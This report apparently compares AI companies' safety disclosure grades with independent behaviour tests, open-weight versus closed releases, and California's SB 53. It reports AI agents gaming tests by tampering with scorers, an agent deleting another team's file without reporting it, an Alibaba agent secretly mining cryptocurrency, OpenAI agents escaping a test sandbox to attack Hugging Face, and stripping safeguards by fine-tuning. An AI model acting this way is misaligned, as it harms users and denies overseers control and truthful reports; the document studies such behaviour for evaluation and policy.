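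Other parts of the Current Harms grade depend on business decisions. A company can lose credit for training on its users' conversations by default, releasing model weights that others can strip of safeguards, or selling to the military. These are legitimate concerns, but grading them does not test what the model does.

### How disclosure affects the other grades

The separation between disclosure and behaviour is weakest in the Risk Assessment domain. The institute says this domain covers assessments that companies have carried out rather than promised, but the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from model cards. For DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the grading sheet's entries on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks are just "Not Mentioned". The three companies behind these models all got an F.

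A company that ran excellent tests and published nothing would get the same entry as one that never tested. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies' control over disclosure makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has the same problem. It reviews several company scorecards and concludes that a lack of insight into internal practices limits all of them.

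Giving no credit for unpublished tests is defensible. Outsiders can't rely on a test they know nothing about, and a scorer who gave companies the benefit of the doubt would reward silence. But the label can mislead, because an F for "Risk Assessment" suggests that a company didn't assess its risks, when the evidence shows only that it didn't publish an assessment.

The distinction matters most for the Chinese companies, which must submit some filings and security assessments to the authorities. But those documents probably don't fill this gap, because China has no binding national rules on frontier risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they could account for the difference.

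The grading scale for Risk Assessment combines the quality of the tests with the danger of the model. An A requires state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential". An F means there is no credible assessment and serious harm is uncontrolled. A developer whose excellent tests reveal a dangerous model fits neither description. Separate scales for the quality of the assessment and the risk it found would solve this.

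Disclosure affects the Current Harms grade too. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this, and the researchers described it in a paper. In their comments on Current Harms, reviewers praised the company's "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity". They were right to reward disclosure, since otherwise a company could improve its record by concealing incidents, but the credit is for Alibaba's honesty rather than the agent's behaviour.

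Information Sharing covers much more than disclosure. Only two of its ten indicators concern technical documents, one for publishing system prompts and one for publishing a specification of how the model should behave. Five concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice, answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Another covers lobbying, so a company could lose credit for its political positions even if it published everything about its models. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill.

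Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both its system prompts and a behaviour specification. OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI has released some prompts. Google publishes neither but has the same B- as OpenAI, so its grade must come from the other indicators. This may help explain why the large American developers lead here. Wan and colleagues, however, found them in the middle of the transparency index, which scores far more technical detail and also includes more open companies such as IBM.

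Answering the survey may raise a company's score in several domains, because the institute uses the answers as evidence on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. The five companies that answered took the top five places overall, averaging 1.83 points against 0.58 for the other four. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the extra evidence and how much from other differences between companies that answer surveys and those that don't. The same uncertainty applies to the companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index.

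Finally, the documents and test results don't always describe the same model. The institute assessed xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1, but the benchmark results are for Grok 4.3. The versions also differed for Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max) and Z.ai (GLM 5 and GLM 5.1). If a developer had retrained a model between versions, even a perfect score for the earlier version's documents would be weak evidence of how the later version behaves.

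### Rating the text of a safety framework

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, avoids some of these problems by scoring only what a company has promised in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to the safety frameworks of 12 companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers can therefore dispute a particular judgement, which they can't do with the confidential grades behind the Safety Index.

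The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. To meet them, a developer would first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and severity of harm. It would then choose measurable warning signs and match each to a required level of protection. For example, it might commit to blocking a given share of jailbreak attempts once its model passes a given score on a bioweapons test. If it couldn't achieve that protection, it would have to pause development or release.

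Companies scored between 8% (Cohere, a Canadian developer) and 34% (Anthropic) against this standard, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
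| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies can copy established practice from other industries, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer. Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, which suggests that companies don't yet know how to do it well or aren't willing to commit to it. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

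Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on a few familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Their plans for a model that escapes human control mostly describe research they hope to do. Many promises are worded so loosely, with phrases such as "may consider", that an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept them.

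The peer ceiling is good evidence that each commitment is practical, since at least one competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, because each company may have chosen the commitments that were easiest for it.

Stelling and colleagues say they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they are or whether companies keep them. A careful company could therefore score badly because its framework is short, while a careless one could raise its score by having a good lawyer draft its framework. The advantage of scoring text is that everyone can see what the score measures.

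The Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain, but its panel decides the grades. Anthropic got a B- there, which looks much better than its 34% from SaferAI. The panel used a more lenient scale and judged later versions of the frameworks, so the difference doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. The panel also considered more than the frameworks' text. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- although neither has a framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, only slightly higher.

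Framework scores are also hard to check against current behaviour, because the most important promises concern situations that haven't happened yet. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Rewriting such a pledge doesn't change a model's benchmark scores, and the effect of the new wording becomes clear only when a model reaches the threshold and the company has to decide what to do.

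### Disclosure grades beside independent tests of cheating

A better comparison would use tests by someone who had no part in grading disclosure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, includes one such test, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

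*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The table shows the cheating rates for four recent models beside their developers' disclosure grades from the Safety Index. The rates for Claude and Grok come from Faisal's article.

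| Developer | Information Sharing grade | Main model in the Safety Index | Model Gray Swan tested | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | B- | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | B- | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | D | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Disclosure grades and cheating rates partly agree. xAI has by far the worst disclosure grade of the four and by far the highest cheating rate. Z.ai also got a D, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists the company's model among the worst performers.

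The pattern does not hold among the three leaders. OpenAI and Google have the same disclosure grade, but Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic discloses the most and came second. Its gap with OpenAI is uncertain because Gray Swan's margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Results depend even more on which model is tested. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, which makes the gap between two of Google's own models (about 55 percentage points) larger than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7 (about 50). Anthropic's models also vary, and Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs. A single disclosure grade for a company can't predict these differences between its models. Across the four companies in the table, the rank correlation between disclosure and honest work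 is 0.63, but it falls to 0.32 when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaces Gemini 4 Neon.

The two assessments also cover different periods. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, and all four models in Gray Swan's column came out later. In July, between the two assessments, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model repository. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in December, but its earlier models were responsible for the July attack, one of the year's most serious cheating incidents.

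A different test of cheating ranks the top two in the opposite order. In July, AISI published an analysis of how often models cheated in its hacking evaluations. AISI counted as cheating any attempt to go beyond the task's scope or break an explicit rule, and used another AI model to check the records of each run. Because that model may have missed some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

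The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for its GPT-5.5, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview.

This comparison has one advantage over Gray Swan's because it tests the models that the Safety Index assessed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The model with better disclosure also cheated less, but only by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 54 of about 475 runs. If Claude had a similar number of runs, the margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus four points, so the result is too close to support a claim about disclosure.

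A model's rank also depends on what kind of behaviour the test measures. Google's newest Gemini models did well on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and files. Depending on the benchmark chosen, the results could suggest that disclosure predicts good behaviour or that it doesn't.

Gray Swan's independence has limits, too. It funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It would be useful to know which companies on its public list are customers. Its results still suit this comparison much better than figures from a developer's own system card, where the developer controls both the disclosure and the test.

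### Whether disclosure predicts behaviour

No published study appears to have tested directly whether models with better documentation behave better. The closest is probably *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which presents measures of transparency and auditability alongside measures of capability, privacy, resistance to attack and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users). It covers four closed and six open-weight models.

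The study can't settle the question and isn't meant to. Its data come from model cards, company reports and independent benchmarks that used different methods, and 13 of the 70 scores in the comparison are estimates. It also gives little weight to its own ranking of the models, because the combined safety score mixes behaviour with disclosure. It is mainly an example of how to report behaviour and disclosure side by side while making clear where each number came from.

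In a proper study, one team would first score the documents for each model at release, without seeing any independent test results. A second team would test the same model versions, all under the same conditions. The researchers would then have to separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of money, model size and general capability.

It would also need many more models than anyone has compared so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 29 independent models, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same company aren't independent, since they share training methods and document templates, so the real numbers would be higher. Gray Swan already has reports on 78 models, although many cover only some of its tests.

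Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that disclosure improves behaviour. A company with a large safety team may produce both better documents and better models, and the models would be no worse if it kept the documents private. Good behaviour could also lead to disclosure, because companies have more reason to publish results that make them look good. Comparing developers at a single moment, as the Safety Index does, can't separate these explanations. Tracking developers over time is more useful. If a developer's models improve on independent tests after it starts publishing a type of result, and those of similar developers don't, disclosure becomes a plausible cause.

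## How closed and open-weight releases differ

Checking a developer's documents against its model's behaviour requires access to the model, which is much easier to get if the developer has published the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). But the weights don't include an account of how the developer built or tested the model, so a developer can publish them and still disclose very little about the model.

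### What outsiders can learn from each kind of release

| What outsiders want to know | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Visible in the downloaded files | Only what the developer publishes |
| Training data | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes |
| Risk tests before release | Only what the developer publishes, though outsiders can run their own tests on the weights | Only what the developer publishes, though outsiders can test through the service or by agreement |
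| Safeguards | Outsiders can test the built-in ones and see how easily they come off, but not what each host has added | Outsiders can probe them, but the developer can change them at any time |
| Usage | Nobody has the full picture, including the developer | The developer has records and chooses what to publish |
| Incidents | Often come to light through victims, researchers or hosting companies | The developer may detect them first and decides what to report |

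Companies that release open weights have their clearest disclosure advantage on architecture. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, five of the 13 companies described their model's architecture in detail, and the topic scores that Wan and colleagues published imply that these were the five with downloadable flagship models. Those companies could hardly avoid disclosing it, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its parts fit together.

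Testers can learn much less about training data from a model's weights. They can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but that doesn't give them a list of sources. Four of the five open developers disclosed how much data they used, while the fifth, AI21 Labs, did not. One closed developer, Writer, also disclosed the amount. Only IBM released the code for training its model.

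*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Sending a model prompts and reading its answers gives only a lower limit on the harm it could do, because an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model or edit the weights directly. A tester with the weights can do the same and get closer to the worst case.

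These tests don't show what the developer found before release. An outsider may discover that a model gives useful advice on bioweapons, but can't tell from the weights whether the developer knew this when it published them. That question is about the developer's conduct, and outsiders can answer it only from the developer's records.

A closed developer can learn much more about how its models are used than an open-weight developer can. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Outsiders can't repeat that analysis without the conversations, and they can't reproduce a company's figures on how many users it has banned without its records. Usage records for open-weight models are scattered across everyone who runs a copy. A joint report from the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide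 use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

This only partly excuses open developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek also run their own apps and paid services, where they can see what customers do. The index covers only channels for which a company has data, yet both scored zero on usage. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored well partly because they stated what information they don't receive from their customers.

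### The index averages by release type

The five open developers in the 2025 index averaged 50 points out of 100, and the eight closed developers averaged 34.9. The published scores reproduce both figures:

- **Open:** (95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) / 5 = 50.0, for IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.
- **Closed:** (72 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 18 + 14 + 14) / 8 = 34.9, for Writer, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI.

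The gap and its standard error are both about 15 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance among so few companies. The medians differ in the opposite direction, at 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones.

Excluding the three leaders that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs), the remaining three open developers average 29.7 and the seven closed developers average 29.6. Wan and colleagues give the average for those three open developers as 30 in one passage and 25.3 in another, but only 30 fits their published scores.

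The two groups have nearly identical averages, but their disclosures are very different. The table shows the share of available points each group earned on selected topics, again excluding the three leaders.

| Topic | Open (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) | Closed (seven companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Model information, including architecture | 75% | 4% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% | 5% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 22% | 12% |
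| Properties of the data | 20% | 0% |
| Risks | 13% | 26% |
| Mitigations in the model | 7% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 39% |
| Usage data | 0% | 17% |
| Acceptable use policy | 53% | 71% |

The open developers disclosed more about what they built, while the closed developers disclosed more about their models' risks and what they do about them. A customer worried about copyright would therefore rank the two groups differently from one worried about misuse, even though the groups' total scores are similar.

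The open group has only three companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of release type. Two of the three are Chinese, and the index team compiled the reports for both. A Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching, but the team acknowledges that it may have missed information and that its questions may reflect Western ideas of oversight.

Some indicators also reward open weights directly. One gives a point for releasing them, and the four on model information include basic facts and architectural details that a developer practically has to publish with the weights. Leaving out these five indicators reduces the gap between open and closed developers overall from 15 points to 11. Among companies outside the top three, leaving them out puts closed developers ahead, 29.4 to 25.7.

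Whether a score should count information that comes with an open-weight model, such as its architecture, depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know what the public can find out should count the architecture however it became public, but someone judging a company's willingness to disclose should give less credit for information that comes with the model.

Three companies changed release type between the 2024 and 2025 editions, allowing a rough comparison over time. IBM and AI21 Labs switched to open weights for their flagship models. IBM's score rose 31 points, while AI21 Labs' fell 9. Mistral switched to a closed flagship and lost 37 points, including every point it had for data, computing and other inputs. Openness may explain some of these changes, but Meta lost 29 points while keeping its weights open, and most of the questions changed between editions.

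*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found a similar split. The median open developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed one, mainly because of better disclosure about data and labour. Closed developers scored two points higher on explaining how they enforce their usage policies and one point higher on policies for model behaviour. They also disclosed more about risks and mitigations.

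That edition's finding on policies is fragile because one or two of the 14 developers account for the difference. Some open developers also lost points on mitigations because they didn't state that they had applied none. A customer would want to know that a model has no mitigations, but a low score in these cases reflects their absence as well as poor documentation.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee even a mediocre disclosure score. Adept had released its weights and was the lowest scorer in 2024, although Wan and colleagues write that the lowest scorer in every edition has been a closed developer.

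### Model cards for 500 open-weight models

The index covers a few large companies, while Chae and colleagues studied 500 Hugging Face models from many more developers. They also counted licences and acceptable use policies.

| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

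The share of models with a use policy depends heavily on whether a policy counts when the model's card and licence don't mention it. Chae and colleagues excluded Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, for this reason. Counting it would have raised the share from about 20% to about 40%. Their rule makes sense for measuring what someone downloading a model will see, but it understates the share of models whose developers have a policy.

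The safety figures are harder to interpret, because the study measured safety content by searching for keywords based on a risk taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It found at least one keyword on information security in 288 cards, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and on harmful bias in 183.

Probably fewer than half of these cards actually discuss such weapons. The keywords for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" counts. The same phrase also counts towards information security. "Synthetic" is a keyword for obscene and abusive content, although in a model card it usually describes training data. A card that explains how to set up a software environment counts towards environmental impact.

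The search could also miss safety information. The list doesn't include "jailbreak", "refusal" or "red team", so a card that reports a careful test of whether the model declines dangerous requests could match few of the keywords. A keyword count can't distinguish "we tested for bias" from "we did not test for bias", or a measured result from a boilerplate warning.

Chae and colleagues measured documentation depth by counting governance keywords in model cards. They found that popular models' cards don't contain more of these keywords, but those models could still be better documented or have better tests behind them. Their finding that cards cluster by company is more convincing, because it also appeared when they compared the overall text of the cards. To measure depth, someone would have to read a sample of cards and score them for completeness with a rubric, which would be slow for 500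 models but feasible for 50.

### What happens when people copy and change a model

A model card describes one version of a model. People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and upload the result under a new name. They may also combine it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The original card may not accompany the new version, and even if it does, its safety results may no longer apply.

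Chae and colleagues describe how safety disclosures become separated from derivative models, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions of a model. They also review earlier research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A card copied from the original model could therefore list a 95% refusal rate for a modified version that refuses almost no harmful requests.

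Many models were also trained with the help of other models that no model card mentions. A developer can train a model on text written by another company's model, or have that model grade the new model's answers, without copying any weights. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because users can't tell whether the new model's refusals and biases come from another model. It also makes testing less informative, because two models that learned from the same source may share a flaw, and a company that uses one to check the other could miss it.

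A permissive open-source licence may also override a developer's separate use policy, such as a ban on using the model to develop weapons. Of the 500 models, 61.4% came with such a licence, most often Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work and doesn't require the user to accept any terms.

Chae and colleagues identify other weaknesses in such policies. US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. An open-source licence is essentially a copyright licence, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Even when a contract is valid, the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see who is breaking it.

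Some developers avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into their own licences, as Meta does for Llama. Others leave users with several sets of terms. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate its larger ones, come under both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from.

When someone else has modified an open-weight model, the original developer's disclosure score gives a customer very little information about the version they are running. A hospital that buys software built on a modified Llama model needs to know who modified it, what they changed and whether they repeated the safety tests. Meta can't provide that information, however complete its model card is.

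### A safety card and a risk framework for open weights

To address these problems, Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. Most of it concerns the model's history and its observed behaviour:

- **Heritage:** the base model, any merging or further training, and any other model that supplied training text or feedback.
- **Alignment:** how the developer trained the model to behave, and whether people or other AI models judged its answers.
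- **Observed behaviour:** how it responds to a direct harmful request, the same request reworded or set in a story, gradual escalation over several turns, and known jailbreaks.
- **Open-weight risks:** how much time, money or computing it takes to remove the safeguards.
- **Gaps:** known failures and anything the developer didn't test.

Anyone who modified the model would have to update or replace its card. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word, and they would have to repeat the safety tests after significant changes. A machine-readable format would let repositories such as Hugging Face automatically track which earlier models a model was derived from.

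The card would have fields for much more useful information than a warning that a model "may produce harmful content". But parts of it are only tick-boxes, and the section for benchmark results is optional. A developer could tick the box stating that the model resists role-play jailbreaks after three attempts to jailbreak it. The rows for observed behaviour are better, especially if the developer also fills in the size of the test set and who judged the answers.

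Developers have the most reason to leave the Heritage section blank. The House Committee on Homeland Security alleges that much of Chinese AI's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that had done this in breach of another company's terms would be very unlikely to disclose it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively. They suggest outside audits and checks by repositories, but their template alone can't provide these.

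They also propose a revised Apache licence that includes the use policy and replaces the copyright notice with a model card. Since people who redistribute Apache-licensed work must keep its notices, they would presumably have to keep the card too. This would address the problem of lost cards among people who follow licences, but not among those who ignore them, such as someone who removes a model's safeguards to sell it to criminals.

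Tse and colleagues put more emphasis on the decision to release the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Their framework, published in November 2026, divides models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model. The developer can publish the weights, along with documentation and a way to report problems.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as releasing the model in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers.
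- **Red:** the model has crossed a defined danger line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

To place a model in a zone, the developer has to estimate what a capable attacker could get from it after retraining it. A model that is in the green zone behind a company's filters might be yellow or red if people can download its weights. The thresholds for open weights should therefore be lower, though the framework gives no numerical formula for setting them.

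A good model card for an open-weight release should report how the model performs on dangerous tasks after the developer has tried to remove its safeguards. A refusal rate measured on the original model is useful to ordinary customers, but it indicates little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

Training data also matters more to the safety of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the data as one of the most durable protections available, because a user can't reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. The protection is incomplete, since someone can still supply the missing information in a prompt. But open developers disclose little about their data, so outsiders can't see whether they have used one of the few safeguards that might survive release.

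The timing of disclosure also matters more for open-weight releases. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model that September. Peer review is a stronger check than most model cards get, and Tse and colleagues cite it as good practice. But any danger that reviewers found would have become public eight months after people began downloading the model.

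Under the framework, developers should retest a model after any material change in its data, training, tools or release method. They should also disclose whether the model reasons at length before answering, and whether monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of a staged release. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights last. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so it is praising its own practice. The framework's recommendations also don't bind Z.ai. Still, it is a meaningful concession for an open-weight developer to accept in print that some models should stay closed.

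### How openness itself is graded

Several schemes grade how open a release is, which is different from how much the developer discloses about it. A company can describe its training code in detail without releasing it, and code that is released may come with no explanation.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't always have to release the data itself.

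The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes. The lowest requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documents such as a model card. The second adds the training and testing code, and the highest adds the training data and a full research paper, among other things. The European Open Source AI Index instead marks a model as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including its data, weights, code, documentation and licence.

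Tse and colleagues describe the first two schemes as treating openness as a spectrum, although the Open Source Initiative's definition works more like a pass-or-fail test. Such a test makes it easy to decide who may use the label, but grading each component is more useful to a researcher, who may need the training code but not the data.

By any of these standards, most well-known "open" models are only partly open. Four of the five open developers in the 2025 transparency index released no code for training their models, so on that evidence they would fail the Open Source Initiative's test. The fifth, IBM, released its training code and described its data in enough detail to earn the index's point for replicability.

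Critics accuse companies of "open-washing" when they call open-weight models open source. Tse and colleagues agree that most publicly released frontier models should be called open-weight, but their profile of Z.ai in the same document credits the company with China's "first open-source trillion-parameter model". The open-source label can benefit companies because it attracts developers and can exempt a model from some documentation duties in the EU.

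The charge is fair when a company uses the label to suggest that outsiders can inspect how it built the model, but less fair when applied to every weights-only release, since weights still give researchers far more than a paid service does. Calling these models "open-weight" would avoid most of the argument.

Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also lower a model's openness grade. Under the usual open-source rules, a licence can't exclude particular uses, so a model whose licence forbids use in weapons doesn't count as open source. Chae and colleagues want more models to have such restrictions, which would make them less open by the Open Source Initiative's standard. Neither an openness grade nor a use policy shows how a model behaves.

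### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing. Readers can compare its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro with what the developer disclosed.

According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the model was the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested by then, with its best results in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In the theory's simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is:

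P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one point better has a 73% chance. Fitting such a formula to many results gives an estimate of each model's ability that accounts for the problems' difficulty. These estimates allow a fair comparison between models that attempted different sets of problems, which raw averages do not.

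The Safety Index recorded that DeepSeek's documents for V4 don't cover biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The government's estimate that V4 was eight months behind suggests that its general abilities resembled those of earlier American models. But that lag is averaged over many subjects, so it doesn't establish what V4 can do in a particular dangerous one.

CAISI directly tested the safeguards of another model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model would help an AI agent develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks and attempts to hijack an agent better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI cautions that anyone running the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

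The proposed safety card would require the developer to disclose this kind of information, but because the weights were public, a government could supply it instead. A customer deciding whether to use GLM-5.2 in an agent can be somewhat reassured by its resistance to hijacking, while a biosecurity official should probably ignore the refusals and examine what biological information the model can provide.

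Tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi models show how quickly such findings become outdated. On 23 July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI, its British counterpart, published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

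CAISI notes that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. That is the right way to compare abilities, but an ordinary attacker using an American model would face those safeguards. The same attacker could avoid them entirely by running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

By December, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most tightly controlled models, on AISI's new simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The tests differed from July's, so the results don't measure how much Kimi improved, but anyone still relying on the July assessment would badly underestimate the danger.

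Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and can monitor how customers use it, whereas Moonshot can't do either for copies of Kimi that people run themselves. Two models with the same test result can therefore pose very different risks, and a disclosure score wouldn't reflect the difference unless it covered how the developer released the model.

The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in the behaviour and security of Chinese models. A model could behave well on every standard test but badly in response to an unusual trigger, and having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the problem. Information about the training data might help investigators decide where to look.

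Governments also concentrate their testing on the most capable new releases. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking because it was the best Chinese model at the time, but nobody is likely to test each of the thousands of modified copies that people upload. For most of those copies, customers have to rely on whatever model card the uploader wrote or test the model themselves.

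## Disclosure duties in US state law and how compliance is judged

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, made some safety disclosures mandatory for developers of the largest models when it took effect in January 2026. These developers must publish a report with each new model, and the biggest companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that he thinks has broken one of its duties, and a court decides whether it has, without awarding points.

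### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the model's parameters times its training tokens, so a model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, about the size of IBM's Granite models, would take about 1/170 of the threshold.

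SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause and most duties concerning dangerous capabilities apply only to these companies. A start-up with a huge model and few sales must still publish a basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. The state might still be able to sue it under more general laws.

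Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so developers of open-weight models have the same duties as developers of closed ones. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is apparently covered only if they use more than 10^26 operations themselves. That leaves out nearly all the modified copies on Hugging Face.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered, because companies disclose little about training compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

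### What developers have to publish or report

| Document | Who owes it | Who sees it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report on a model | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | The public | By release |
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days |
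| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

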